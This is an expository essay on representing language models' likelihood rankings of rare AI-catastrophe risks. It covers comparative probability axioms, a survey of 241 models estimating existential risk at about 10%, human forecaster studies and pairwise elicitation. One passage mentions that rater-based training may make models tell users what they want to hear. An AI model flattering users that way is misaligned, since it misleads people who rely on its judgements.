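# Representing an AI system's graded likelihood judgements about rare risk events

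## Ranking rare risks by likelihood, and what it takes to put numbers on the ranking

A comparative likelihood judgement is a judgement that one event is more likely than another, less likely, or equally likely, with no number attached. A likelihood ranking is the set of these judgements that a person or system makes over a list of events. Since the 1930s, mathematicians and philosophers have studied when a ranking has enough structure to support numerical probabilities. The question now also applies to large language models, because researchers ask them how likely various AI disasters are and some analysts feed the answers into risk models.

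Catastrophic AI events have few or no precedents, so nobody can check a stated probability of 0.1% against a track record. The event will very probably not happen whether the right figure is 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. A comparison ("misuse is likelier than loss of control") looks easier to give. *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea through several writers. Bernard Koopman (1940) treated "more likely than" as the basic intuition and numbers as a later construction on top of it. Patrick Suppes (1994) thought people can realistically make comparisons directly but not numerical judgements. Comparisons also appear steadier over time than point estimates. These claims are about people, and whether they hold for language models is an empirical question.

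A claim that one rare event is more likely than another is no easier to check against real outcomes than a numerical probability, since usually neither event happens. But an outsider can check whether a model's many comparisons are consistent with each other.

### The five risks

One example serves throughout. Take the first AI-linked incident before 2036 to kill at least 1,000 people, and sort it by its main cause:

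- a: biological misuse
- b: a cyber attack
- c: loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it
- d: military use
- e: an accident in a critical system, such as a power grid

The remaining possibility, n, is that no such incident happens. Only one incident can be the first, and we assign it only one main cause, so exactly one of the six possibilities comes true. An event can also be a group of possibilities. For example, {a, c} is the event that the first incident is either biological misuse or loss of control. Six possibilities make 64 groups, counting the empty one. All the answers about these events below are invented for illustration, not taken from a real model.

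### De Finetti's axioms

Bruno de Finetti proposed a few conditions for a likelihood ranking. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* gives the standard version. Here X ≽ Y means "X is at least as likely as Y", X ≻ Y means "X is strictly more likely than Y", ∅ is the impossible event and Ω is the certain one.

1. Completeness: for any two events, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. A model has to place biological misuse (a) against loss of control (c) somehow, if only as a tie.
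2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. A model that ranks b above a, and a above c, has to rank b above c.
3. No event falls below the impossible one: X ≽ ∅. However remote an accident in a critical system (e) seems, it cannot be less likely than something that cannot happen.
4. The certain event ranks above the impossible one: Ω ≻ ∅. "One of the five happens, or none does" is strictly likelier than a contradiction.
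5. Additivity: if Z overlaps with neither X nor Y, then X ≽ Y exactly when X ∪ Z ≽ Y ∪ Z, where ∪ joins two events into one group. A model that ranks b above a has to rank {b, d} above {a, d}, because military use (d) adds the same amount to both sides.

Ibeling and colleagues show that the additivity axiom is equivalent to a rule of thumb that two events can be compared by removing the outcomes they share and comparing the rest. Comparing {a, c, d} with {b, c, d} is then the same as comparing a with b. Together with the third axiom, additivity also implies that a group can never rank below one of its members. For example, the third axiom says that c is at least as likely as the impossible event, and adding b to both sides shows that {b, c} is at least as likely as b alone.

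All of this can be disputed. Konek offers a counterexample to completeness: he has no opinion on whether copper is more likely to pass £2 a pound by a certain year than nickel is to pass £3, and he doesn't judge them equally likely either. Some philosophers go further and hold that thin evidence *ought* to leave a ranking with gaps. The evidence on AI catastrophes is very thin, so the objection has some force here. Experiments can also hide these gaps, because a question that allows only "a" or "c" as a reply will produce a complete ranking even from a model with no view.

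Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described a well-known case in which people violate additivity. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, seemingly because they favour whichever bet has known odds. Something similar could happen with the five risks, since accidents in critical systems have a long record outside AI and loss of control has almost none. This is a guess about where to look, not a finding about models.

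### Three strengths of numerical representation

Suppose a model ranks the single risks b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c ≻ e. What would it mean to put numbers on this ranking?

The weakest kind of representation uses numbers that preserve only the order. Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many events can be represented this way. The five risks could be scored 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 7, 6, 5 and 4. But sums of such scores are not meaningful, because two sets that rank the individual risks identically can give opposite answers about whether "loss of control or an accident" (c or e) is likelier than biological misuse (a). In the first set, c and e add up to 3, which is less than the 4 for a. In the second, they add up to 9, which is more than the 7 for a.

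A probability function gives the certain event the number 1, gives no event a negative number, and gives a group of non-overlapping events the sum of their numbers. A ranking is representable if some probability function p matches it for all events, including groups, so that X ≽ Y exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y). Every representable ranking satisfies de Finetti's axioms. De Finetti conjectured that, for finitely many possibilities, every ranking that satisfies the axioms is representable. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a ranking over five possibilities. The section "A ranking of five risks that no probabilities can match" works through their counterexample.

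Real experiments never ask about every pair, so they need a slightly looser notion of agreement. Konek describes one called strong agreement. The probability function must match every comparison in the ranking, giving X a strictly higher probability than Y if X ranks strictly higher, but it can order the pairs missing from the ranking in any way. An incomplete ranking can also be represented by a set of probability functions, where X ranks at least as high as Y only if every function in the set makes X at least as probable as Y. A test on a handful of pairs can therefore show at best that at least one probability function fits the answers so far.

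A finite ranking does not normally determine a unique probability function, which would be the strongest kind of representation. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) treats each representable ranking without ties as a class of probability measures that all produce the same order. This class is very wide for rare events.

Two probability functions can divide the total risk in the same proportions but disagree about its size. In this example, both assign 40% of the total risk to b (a cyber attack), 25% to a, 16% to d, 11% to c and 8% to e. The first function puts the total risk at 0.1%, so a cyber attack has a probability of 0.04%. The second puts it at 40%, so a cyber attack has a probability of 16%. Yet both functions rank all 64 events identically. Any group that contains n ranks above any group that does not, since n alone has more than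 half the probability in both functions. The order of two groups without n depends only on the proportions. If both groups contain n, additivity means that removing it from both leaves their order unchanged, so the comparison is again among the five risks. Even a complete and coherent ranking of these events therefore does not distinguish a remote possibility of AI catastrophe from a nearly even chance.

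The 64 events form 2,016 pairs. In 1,024 of them, only one side contains n, and any model that rates "no such incident" as more likely than not will order them all correctly, even with no information about AI. The informative pairs are the others, which reduce to 90 comparisons among the five risks and their groups once we remove the shared parts and set aside the trivial comparisons with the impossible event. Some of those 90 follow from others by transitivity or additivity. An evaluation that includes pairs with n on only one side will report a high rate of coherence, but that rate will be very weak evidence that the model ranks the risks coherently.

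To yield probabilities as well as an order, the ranking has to include events whose probability everyone knows. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023), following a proof by the statistician Leonard Savage, gives conditions under which exactly one probability function fits the ranking. Together, these conditions guarantee that the certain event can be split into n equally likely pieces for every whole number n. If k is the largest number of pieces that together are still less likely than an event X, then k/n approximates the probability of X, and it approaches the exact value as n grows.

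Coin tosses supply suitable pieces, and an event of known probability used this way is called a reference event. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If a model ranks loss of control as more likely than any one sequence but less likely than getting either of any two, its probability for loss of control lies between 1/1,024 and 2/1,024 (roughly 0.1% to 0.2%). More tosses narrow the range, but the model must then give sensible answers about very unlikely sequences. To reach probabilities below 0.001%, it has to compare loss of control with seventeen heads in a row. The theorem assumes that the model can make such comparisons without error, however finely the probabilities are divided, which is an idealisation for people and presumably for models as well.

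### What counts as the model's judgement

Whether the model ranks b above a depends on the elicitation, meaning the wording of the question, the format of the answer and the number of repeats. "The model's judgement" can refer to at least three different things.

The simplest method is to ask the model whether a or c is more likely, or to ask for a percentage for each, and record its stated answer.

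A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then, usually, drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different replies, so an experimenter may ask it a hundred times and record how often each reply appears. If 70 replies name a and 30 name c, the natural reading is that the model ranks a above c. The 70% is the rate at which the model gives a particular reply. It is not the probability of a biological incident, and it is not obviously a degree of confidence in the comparison. Repeated questioning is easier to interpret with models than with people, because a person remembers the earlier rounds, whereas a model starts each new conversation in the same state, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

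The third candidate skips the sampling and reads the token probability directly. This is the probability the model assigns to "a" as the next token, or to "yes" after the question whether c will happen. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, base their account of a model's credence, its degree of belief, on next-token probabilities alone. When the reply is a single token and the sampling leaves the probabilities unchanged, the frequency over many runs approximates the token probability. The two can differ when the model writes out some reasoning first. For a rare event, a model could write "0.1%" when asked for a number and still put 4% on the token "yes", because some of that 4% reflects how often people write "yes" after questions of this kind.

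### Whether models have credences at all

A sceptic will say that looking for coherence is misguided, because coherence is a demand on beliefs and a language model has none. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because the standard doesn't apply to it. If language models are like the toaster in this respect, an incoherent ranking of the five risks is not a failing.

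Their argument for the sceptical side grants that a model has internal states that represent the world, but holds that a state can represent without being a belief. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. If a model has only learned to continue text, the standard for its internal states is whether they help to predict the next token, not whether they are true. Even an accurate internal model of the world is only a means to that end. They conclude that none of these states is a belief. Suppose, for example, that people write about loss of control (c) far more often than about accidents in power grids (e). A model that ranks c above e may then have learned only which risk is written about more, and nothing about which is more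 likely.

Hofweber and colleagues apply this argument only to models that have just learned to continue text. The models people normally talk to, such as ChatGPT, have had further training. Developers often base that training on human ratings of a model's answers, and raters can reward truthfulness. They argue that rewarding truthfulness gives the model's internal states a new standard of correctness, so those states can become beliefs. They conclude that coherence norms apply to some language models and not to others.

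Training a model on raters' judgements of truthfulness probably helps less with questions about catastrophes than with questions about capital cities. Raters can check an answer about the capital of France, but not whether 0.1% is the right probability for loss of control, so they can only reward an answer for sounding measured. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this kind of training, in passing, as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. Training for truthfulness in general may still improve answers to questions that no rater could mark, but that would need evidence.

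Herrmann and Levinstein also reply more directly that the sceptic cannot infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so was useful. A model might likewise track truth because that helps it predict text. Whether it does is an open question, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for settling it for a given internal representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to different degrees, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like.

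On this view, testing for coherence doesn't presuppose that the model has beliefs, because coherence is one of the standards for deciding whether it does. Incoherent comparisons of the five risks would support the sceptic's conclusion for those events, while coherent ones would be some evidence that the model meets one of the four requirements. Coherence alone can't show that the model has beliefs, since a spreadsheet of probabilities can be perfectly coherent and has none. Nobody can measure accuracy for events without precedents.

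Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal differs from most experiments, however, because they want to look inside the model with probes, small separate programs meant to detect a judgement from its internal activity. They distrust the behavioural methods that economists use with people. One can offer a person a dollar if P happens or a dollar if Q happens and see which they take, but a model cannot collect the dollar and there is little reason to think it would care. (The classic betting argument for coherence, the Dutch book, is discussed with the stock-return experiment.) Applying their coherence standard to a model's answers rather than its internal states extends it beyond its original purpose.

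An analyst who needs inputs for a risk model may not have to settle the dispute. The model adds and multiplies probabilities, so if no probability function fits the inputs, its output has no clear meaning, whatever the inputs are evidence of.

### Whether comparisons are easier to test than numbers

Ibeling and colleagues doubt the opening suggestion that comparisons are safer to ask for than numbers. Their reasons apply to AI models with little change.

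One reason is the number of questions. Comparing five single risks takes only ten pairs, but whether probabilities can represent the ranking also depends on comparisons between groups of risks, which brings the total to 90. Ten risks would require 28,501 comparisons. Collecting five numbers is much quicker, and one can check their sum at a glance. Another reason is that, since the work of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people's comparisons break even the rule that a part cannot be likelier than the whole.

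Comparisons do seem more robust to noise. A judgement holds under small changes when the two likelihoods are far apart, and Ibeling and colleagues suspect that the absence of numbers has nothing to do with it. For example, "C is more than twice as likely as D" may be quite stable even though it contains a number, whereas the slightest change in either likelihood should upset "A and B are equally likely", which contains none.

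Their formal results support the same conclusion. Deciding whether any probability function fits a given set of plain comparisons is NP-complete, which makes it one of the standard hard problems of computer science. Allowing sums, so that one can express "b is at least twice as likely as e", makes the task no harder. It also simplifies the theory, because a short finite list of axioms suffices, whereas no finite list suffices for plain comparisons. The difficulty increases with conditional comparisons, such as "is a cyber attack likelier given a war than loss of control is given a treaty?" Conditional probabilities are ratios, so comparing them involves multiplication even when the question contains no numbers. This moves the task into ∃ℝ, the class of problems about solving polynomial equations and inequalities in real numbers, which computer scientists believe to be harder.

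Comparisons of likelihood can determine an exact probability, even an irrational one, without including any numbers. Suppose someone judges "A and B both happen" to be exactly as likely as not, and judges A given B to be exactly as likely as B. The first judgement makes the probability of "A and B" one half. The second then requires one half divided by p(B) to equal p(B), so p(B) is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

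Ibeling and colleagues conclude that the useful boundary is between addition and multiplication, and that it is unclear whether comparisons have any special empirical standing. Ratio questions are therefore worth asking alongside plain comparisons when questioning a model about rare risks. The probabilities of rare events can differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and "is b more than ten times as likely as e?" may well get a steadier answer than "is a likelier than d?" when a and d are close.

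## 241 language models asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe

The simplest method is to ask a model for a single number. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026), a psychologist at the University of Jena, put one question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He took it word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to compare the models' answers with theirs. The question was how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome is far worse than any of the five risks, which require only 1,000 deaths to qualify, and the question sets no end date.

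Each model had to reply in JSON, a text format that a program can read. The reply contained a probability between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as the model needed, and a lower and an upper bound between which the probability should lie with 90% confidence. The model also had to explain itself in at most 150 words and pick the most likely primary cause from four:

- malicious use: people deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm
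- AI race: competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them
- organisational risks: accidents, leaks and poor safety culture
- rogue AI: people fail to control systems much more intelligent than themselves

The order of the causes changed at random from call to call, so that no cause could gain from its place in the list.

Many current models let the user choose how much reasoning they write out before answering. Kauk queried every model at each setting it offers, from no reasoning to the maximum, and repeated every query five times. The models had no web access, so they could not look up a poll while answering. Of 3,330 calls, 3,220 produced a usable reply.

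### What the models answered

At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question disagreed with one another far more. Their median was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability, and the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed more closely with each other. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released on or after that date. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates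 than American ones, although a joint test of all the regions fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Extra reasoning hardly changed the estimates but widened the intervals, mostly upwards. Compared with a medium setting, maximum reasoning raised the upper bound by 2.7 percentage points, and switching reasoning off lowered it by 1.5.

The models largely agreed on the cause. At default settings, they named rogue AI in 88% of answers, the AI race in 10%, organisational risks in 1% and malicious use in less than 0.5%.

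### Asking once and asking five times

The same model often gave different estimates on different runs. Kauk measures this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation among answers that comes from lasting differences between the models and settings. It was 0.54 for a single run, so nearly half the variation among single answers came from chance differences between runs. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.85.

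If the noise is about equal for all models, these figures allow a rough estimate of its size in percentage points. The five-run averages had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across models. For single answers, the standard deviation would be about 5.8 points across models and about 3.9 points across repeated runs of the same model. Two single answers from the same model would typically differ by four or five points. If an analyst asks one model once and gets 8%, then asks another once and gets 12%, that is weak evidence that the second model tends to give higher probabilities, because another run of the first could easily have given 12%. Averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation due to chance to about 1.7 points.

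One call is nearly enough to learn the rough level, since almost any call will return something around 10%. It isn't enough to compare models or to notice that a new version has changed its answer. It's also risky to put a single answer into a risk model, as a later section describes, because 6% and 14% are both ordinary answers, and multiplying by 14% instead of 6% more than doubles the result.

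The intraclass correlation of 0.54 is low partly because it compares noise with the differences between models, which are small here. If the models' answers were spread as widely as the researchers', with the same noise, the correlation would exceed 0.95. Averaging makes the models' agreement look slightly closer relative to the researchers', since each model's figure is usually a mean of five answers and each researcher answered once. But even 5.8 points is only a quarter of the researchers' standard deviation of 23.0, so the models do agree more closely than the researchers.

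The top cause also varied between runs. All runs put the same cause at the top in 72% of the combinations of model and setting.

### How much of a ranking the answers contain

The 88% is the share of replies that named rogue AI, not a probability, so multiplying it by the 10% (to get 8.8%) does not give the probability of a rogue AI catastrophe. Nor does the small share of replies naming malicious use mean that its probability is close to zero. A hundred people who know that a bag holds 40 red balls, 35 blue and 25 green would all name red as the colour they are most likely to draw, but the chance of drawing blue is still 35%.

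The answers do support some weaker conclusions. Assume that the four causes are exclusive and exhaustive, so that every such catastrophe has exactly one primary cause from the list. Take a model that gives a total of 10% and names rogue AI. Four numbers that add up to 10% cannot all be below 2.5%, so the largest, rogue AI, has at least 2.5%. Malicious use can have almost 5%, since it only has to stay below rogue AI and the two have to fit within the 10%. All three of these invented splits would produce the same reply:

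| | Rogue AI | AI race | Organisational risks | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Two main causes | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 4.9% |
| One main cause | 9.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Someone who wants to prevent the catastrophe should worry about all four causes roughly equally under the first split, but almost entirely about one cause under the last.

Four causes and their groups allow 25 comparisons once we remove shared parts, by the same count that gave 90 for the five risks. Naming rogue AI as the likeliest cause settles 12 of them. Three compare rogue AI with each other cause, and the other nine follow because adding a cause to a group cannot make the group less likely. The remaining 13 stay open, including the whole order of the other three causes and whether rogue AI is likelier than those three together. The answers also leave very little to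 test for coherence, since a model that names only the likeliest cause can't contradict itself about the rest. Direct questions about every pair, which the next section covers, would at least settle the order of the single causes.

The assumption that the causes are exclusive is doubtful, because the prompt stated that they can interact and asked for the most important driver. If a company in a race deploys a system and then fails to control it, the catastrophe fits both "AI race" and "rogue AI", and a model could give either as the primary cause. The outcome specified in the question probably affects the answers too. Permanent disempowerment of humanity is close to a description of loss of control, whereas a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen could kill many thousands of people without coming near extinction. A model could therefore name rogue AI here and, without contradiction, rank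 biological misuse (a) above loss of control (c) among the five risks.

### Whether agreement among the models is evidence

If 241 independent experts had studied a question and nearly all had answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, most people would take the agreement seriously. The average of 241 independent judgements with the same spread as the models' answers would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points.

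The 241 models are not independent, because developers train them on much of the same text and many are versions of one another. Suppose each model's answer is the probability that the evidence supports, plus an error that all the models share, plus an error of its own. Close agreement shows that the individual errors are small, but we can't use it to estimate the shared error, because that error shifts every answer by the same amount.

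By a standard formula, if the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of n equally good models is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 241 models, that is fewer than ten independent models if ρ is 0.1 and about two if ρ is 0.5. Nobody can measure ρ for this question without a right answer to compare the estimates with, but the overlap in the models' training text makes a value near zero hard to believe.

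Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements. He thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by alignment, the further training that developers use to make a model behave as they intend. In his count, 18% of the explanations contain a word such as "survey", "poll", "expert" or "researcher". The count is crude, since an explanation can mention safety researchers without citing any poll, and a model can repeat a poll without saying so. The models' 10% matches neither the median nor the mean answer of the researchers who were asked the same question. If the models are repeating something, it is probably a mixture of polls and commentary rather than that one survey.

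He points to two patterns beyond the simple averages. The more expensive models give higher risk estimates, and longer reasoning raises the upper end of models' estimates without moving their best guess. He also considers whether the more capable models might be drawing on some knowledge of their own abilities, since other experiments have found that models can partly predict their own behaviour. He says the results would fit that idea but do not show it.

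Neither pattern seems hard to explain without self-knowledge. A more capable model may have absorbed more of the specialist writing on AI risk, whose authors tend to be worried. A model that writes more before answering will mention more ways for things to go wrong, which would naturally widen its interval. The stability of the estimate under extra reasoning could mean that the models hold a settled view, or that they repeat a familiar figure however much they reason. To separate these explanations better, Kauk proposes training models on text with the published estimates removed and checking whether they still give 10%.

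### How people answer comparable questions

People do not give a consistent answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). In the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

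The gap was wider for AI alone. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interview the institute's research director, who helped run the tournament. According to Karger, AI experts initially put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. After months of argument, with cash prizes for persuasive explanations, their estimates were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

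Experts and superforecasters may agree more about the order of risks than about their probabilities. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the report's figures for extinction through nuclear war as 0.55% from experts in that field and 0.074% from superforecasters. Both groups put the risk from AI a little over five times higher than that from nuclear war. This compares only two risks, and different experts supplied the two expert figures. But the institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Part of a stated probability therefore seems to reflect a person's general tendency to give high numbers, which a ranking leaves out.

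The end date can also affect the answer. In a later project, Karger's team brought together about 11 people on each side of the debate. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, they answered 40% and 30%. Kauk's question has no end date, and the risk over all time cannot be smaller than the risk by 2100. A model that answers 10% could therefore agree with the sceptics about this century, but not with the worried group.

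For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks separately, which yields something closer to a ranking. Their Delphi study had several rounds, in which experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period 2025 to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

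The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments add no new protections. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which covers both misuse and loss of control, and 21.0% for weapons and cyber attacks. If governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates would fall to 12%, and no risk would fall below 5%.

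One disaster can count under several of these categories, so the panel did not contradict itself by giving eighteen risks probabilities of 10% or more. Those probabilities add up to at least 180%, which would be incoherent if only one of the risks could happen. Because the categories overlap, readers can't add the figures to get a total probability or treat them like the probabilities of the five risks.

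The panel's ranking differs from the models' choice of cause. The panel put AI misalignment, where systems pursue goals that nobody intended, at about 17%, below weapons and cyber attacks, although misalignment is the closest match to rogue AI. This doesn't show that either the experts or the models are wrong, because the Delphi study counts a $100 billion cyber attack as a catastrophe, and such an attack is nowhere near extinction. The ranking is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for weapons and cyber attacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. Each expert rated only familiar risks, so the 24 figures come from different groups of between 34 and 163 people, and the combined ranking may not match any single expert's view.

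Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most, which produced a different order. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on that list but twentieth by average severity. The change of question from severity to concern is one possible reason, and another is that the experts this time also judged risks outside their own field.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

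The largest recorded effect of elicitation in this area comes from members of the public. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team recruited several hundred people online and asked them the tournament's questions about extinction. Their medians, 2% for AI and 5% for all causes, fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The team then went back to the same people with a list of eight or ten reference events, including a coin landing tails and a newborn becoming US president (about a 1 in 10 million chance). With this list, people gave a median of 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower than before by a factor of 600,000, and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

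It is unclear which change caused the fall. Karger attributes it to the list of reference events, but readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the format had also changed, from percentages to "1 in X". One reader argued that each format suggests a different range, because people mostly see percentages between 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and mostly see "1 in X" in lotteries. Another suspected the list, and proposed testing the two explanations by showing one group rare reference events written as percentages and another group common ones written as "1 in X".

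Other research suggests that format alone has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone expressing the same mild worry in both formats would therefore name a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. This matches the direction of the difference in the public survey, but it hardly explains a factor of 600,000.

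A follow-up suggests that the list influenced people's answers. When Karger's team removed the rarest events from it, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger can't tell whether they are badly calibrated or are trying to say that the risk is very low. If they mean that the risk is very low, they have made a comparative likelihood judgement that extinction caused by AI is no more likely than the rarest event on the list. This judgement sets an upper limit on their probability, and recording it as "1 in 10 million" mistakenly treats that limit as an estimate. The coin-toss method in the previous section avoids this mistake by asking people to compare the event with both more likely and less likely outcomes.

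Reference events can also improve an answer. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer is around 1 in 50,000. He admits that one success proves little, but researchers know how often stings kill people, so they can use questions like this one to find out which formats produce accurate answers about rare events.

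Experts may be less suggestible than the public. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on experts because most had settled views, and on superforecasters because they regularly work with probabilities. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tested this. Wording does affect AI researchers' answers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some questions asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others asked for the probability of the event by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the researchers' answers differed between them on every prediction question.

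No published study appears to have repeated the public survey's format test on language models. The closest studies use percentages or similar scales. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) varies the advice given to a model, such as a warning against anchoring on initial values, but its prompts repeatedly require the form "Forecast: X%". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks models to turn words such as "unlikely" into a whole number from 0 to 100, which leaves no value between impossible and 1%. In its preliminary tests, models sometimes read the scale backwards, treating higher numbers as less likely. In "1 in X", a higher X does mean less likely, so a similar confusion could reverse a model's ranking. A fixed denominator, such as "X in a million", avoids this.

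Kauk's prompt allowed any number of decimal places, so a model could have answered 0.00000003. It is unknown whether the 10% figure would change if the prompt asked for "1 in X" or included a list of rare events. His 3,330 calls cost about $35, and testing both formats with and without the list would need only four versions of the prompt. The test should ask about several risks, because a new format could divide every estimate by a thousand without changing their order.

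## Which is more likely? Pairwise questions put to four AI agents

Kauk asked each model only for the most likely cause. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2) a short list of propositions and asked which was more likely in every possible pair. He then gave the same models data on the same topics and had them work as agents, able to open files, run code and choose their own methods. This lets us check whether a model's likelihood ranking predicts its later conclusions.

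### 162 questions per domain

Yang wrote three propositions in each of three domains:

- medicine: COVID-19 vaccination, regular alcohol use or an unnamed "exposure X" increases the risk of pharyngeal cancer, a rare cancer of the throat
- elections: fraud benefited a candidate in the 2024 presidential election in the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country X
- geopolitics: China against Taiwan, Turkey against Cyprus, or an unnamed state A against an island state B would achieve decisive success in a 2028 conflict

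Although the cancer is rare, the models only had to judge whether a causal claim about it is true, not how likely anyone is to get it. That claim is well established for alcohol, so the medical ranking is much easier than a ranking of the five risks.

The three propositions form three pairs. Yang asked about each pair in 54 ways (nine versions of the question, three phrasings of the propositions and two orders), which gives 162 comparisons per domain for each agent. The only permitted replies were "A" and "B", which ruled out ties and abstentions.

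Presenting each pair in both orders prevents a habit of choosing the first claim from creating a ranking, though the habit could still hide one. A model that always replied "A" would choose each proposition 27 times out of 54, so the two would tie.

The nine versions of the question include asking which claim is more likely, more plausible or deserving of higher credence, and which the model would bet on. They help show whether a result depends on the wording, as it would if a model favoured Venezuela only when the question contained the word "plausible". The three phrasings of each claim vary the grammar, for example by making either alcohol or the risk of cancer the subject of the sentence. Both claims in a comparison have the same phrasing, so a difference in style can't affect the choice.

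The geopolitical phrasings are not quite equivalent. One begins "If a contingency between China and Taiwan occurred in 2028", while another puts the conflict and the victory in a single statement, which a model could read as a prediction that both will happen. Someone who thinks that a war over Taiwan is more likely than one over Cyprus, but that Turkey would be more likely than China to win, could rank the pair either way depending on the reading. Questions about AI risks need the same care, because "loss of control will kill 1,000 people" is far less likely than "if operators lose control of an AI system, it will kill 1,000 people".

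### From choices to strengths

Yang summarises the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each proposition j a log-strength θ_j and predicts how often a model will choose j over k:

Pr(j chosen over k) = exp(θ_j) / (exp(θ_j) + exp(θ_k))

Writing s_j for the strength exp(θ_j), the predicted probability that proposition j wins against proposition k is s_j / (s_j + s_k). A proposition with three times the strength of another should win three quarters of their comparisons. Only differences between log-strengths matter, since adding the same amount to all of them changes no prediction. Yang fits each agent and domain separately, so a log-strength of 2 in medicine can't be compared with a log-strength of 2 in elections.

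The usual estimate is the set of log-strengths that makes the observed choices most probable. This fails when a model always makes the same choice between two items. If it chooses alcohol over the vaccine 54 times out of 54, a larger difference in log-strength always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. Yang therefore adds half a win to each side of every pair.

Suppose a model chooses a cyber attack (b) over biological misuse (a) 51 times and the reverse 3 times. The adjusted counts are 51.5 and 3.5. Taken alone, this pair gives a strength ratio of 51.5 / 3.5, or about 14.7, and a difference in log-strength of about 2.7.

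With three propositions, the statistical model has to fit all three pairs together. If an AI model always chooses b over a, a over military use (d), and b over d, each pair alone would give a ratio of 54.5 / 0.5, or 109. But the ratio of b to d must equal the ratio of b to a multiplied by the ratio of a to d, and 109 times 109 is nearly 12,000. The best compromise is a ratio of about 55 for each neighbouring pair and about 3,000 for b to d. These figures depend heavily on the number of questions. With ten times as many questions, all answered the same way, they would be about 540 and 290,000, even though the AI model's judgements had not changed.

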